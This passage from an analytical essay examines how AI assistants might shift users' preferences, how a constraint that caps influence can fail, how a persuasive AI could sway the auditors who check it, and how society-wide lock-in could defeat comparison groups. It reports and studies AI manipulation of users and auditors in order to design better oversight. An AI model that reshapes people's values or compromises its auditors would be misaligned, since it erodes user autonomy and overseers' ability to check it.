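Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

The function d measures the distance between the two. The constraint requires Δ(t) to stay below a maximum δ_max at every step, and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps to stay within a budget B. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational system, it could be a human tutor's influence, which would leave room for a bored student to start enjoying mathematics.

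The proposal has not been tested experimentally, and it leaves the distance measure, the baseline and both limits open. Its formula can also measure zero influence when the assistant is certain to change Alice. Suppose her concern for her health would stay at 7 out of 10 under the baseline, and the assistant is equally likely to leave it at 4 or at 10. The expected value is still 7, so the measured influence is zero. The budget also keeps running down after a change is complete. If each week counts as a step, a lasting shift of 0.5 uses up a budget of 10 in 20 weeks, even if Alice is glad of the shift and the assistant has done nothing since. As under Harms's penalty, the assistant would then have a reason to change her back.

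Kanwal and Tran combine this cap with other constraints. One requires that, under their final preferences, the person does not regret what happened. Once soothed, Alice would not regret it, so only the cap and a rule against making factual errors worse could protect her earlier wishes.

### When the checker is influenced too

These protections rely on the results being judged by someone the system hasn't influenced. An auditor who questions a system, reads its explanations or uses it to summarize evidence may not stay independent.

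*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, then rated their agreement again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

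The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight more hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Until then, the AI had averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

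Hackenburg and colleagues mention influence on auditors as a risk but didn't test it. The people in their policy experiments heard one side of a question and had no duty to check it, whereas an auditor has time, records and colleagues. But knowledge offered only modest protection in the experiments. The AI led human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less.

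One easy precaution, suggested by the result with the slower AI, is to limit how much a system may write to its auditor. The auditor could still be swayed, since the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Auditors could also write down their criteria before they first contact the system, and have a colleague reach a separate verdict from the raw records without reading the system's explanations. This takes more staff time, and the colleague may lack information that only the system can supply.

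### When everyone uses the system

If nearly everyone uses AI assistants, there may be no unaffected group left to compare users with. Even the few people who avoid assistants will have colleagues and teachers who use them, and will read newspapers produced with them. Comparing the users of two assistants won't reveal a change that both assistants cause. If each raises its users' ratings of constant reassurance by two points, the comparison will show no difference between the two groups.

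An AI judge's standard can shift along with people's, even if the judge has never been a user of the system, because developers train it on human writing and ratings. If people's standards have moved by two points and 60% of a judge's training data is recent, its standard might move by about 1.2 points. This calculation is deliberately simple, but it shows how an AI judge could come to agree with users because both had changed. A developer could keep an older judge for comparison, as long as it can still interpret what people write.

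Research on such society-wide effects consists mostly of models and arguments. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as feedback loops entrenching confident false beliefs across a population. In its mathematical model, this happens when people and language models learn from each other and trust each other too much. In its simulations, diversity also falls before beliefs become fixed. The observational evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, where the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions. The paper presents this as partial support for the hypothesis. The narrowing falls short of showing lock-in, because people can discuss fewer ideas without believing anything false, and a new version may attract different users or uses.

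Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, take part and make decisions. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and institutions could drift away from what people want without any sudden takeover. For a checker, the worry is that the institutions that might notice a change in people's standards would be changing too. The paper describes how this could happen but does not report that it has.

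### The case for letting the standard change

If a developer responded by archiving today's standards and judging every future system by them, the archive would keep those systems from helping people correct the errors the standards surely contain. For example, an assistant that treated husbands and wives as equals would have scored lower under a standard archived in 1950.

Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of this danger. A user's values V move toward the values E that suit current conditions, while an assistant pulls them back toward M, its record of what the user valued in the past. If E moves at a steady speed v, and random changes and social influence play no part, their equations give a constant gap between E and V:

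gap = (v / w)(1 + α / λ)

Here w is how fast the user learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how fast the assistant's record follows the user. With v = 0.01, w = 0.1 and no assistant, the gap is 0.1. Adding an assistant with α = 0.3 and a slow record (λ = 0.1) increases the gap to 0.4. With a faster record (λ = 0.5), the gap is 0.16.

Approval wouldn't reveal the problem, because people in this model use an assistant more when its record matches their values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances. The researchers call the result a trust trap.

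This is a good argument against a frozen record, but it depends on the assumption that some set of values suits current conditions and that people move toward those values as they learn. If the assistant caused a change in the user's preferences, a record that updates quickly will adopt that change as the new standard. Updating quickly therefore reduces lock-in but makes self-ratifying endorsement easier.

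Keeping a series of dated records of people's preferences avoids having to choose one update speed for every purpose. The assistant can work from the latest record, while the checker compares it with earlier ones and looks into any large change. If people's views on a subject began to shift years before the assistant's release, the assistant probably didn't start the shift, and an old record is a weak reason to resist it. If the shift began within weeks of an update and only among the people who received it, the checker should read their conversations before accepting the new standard.
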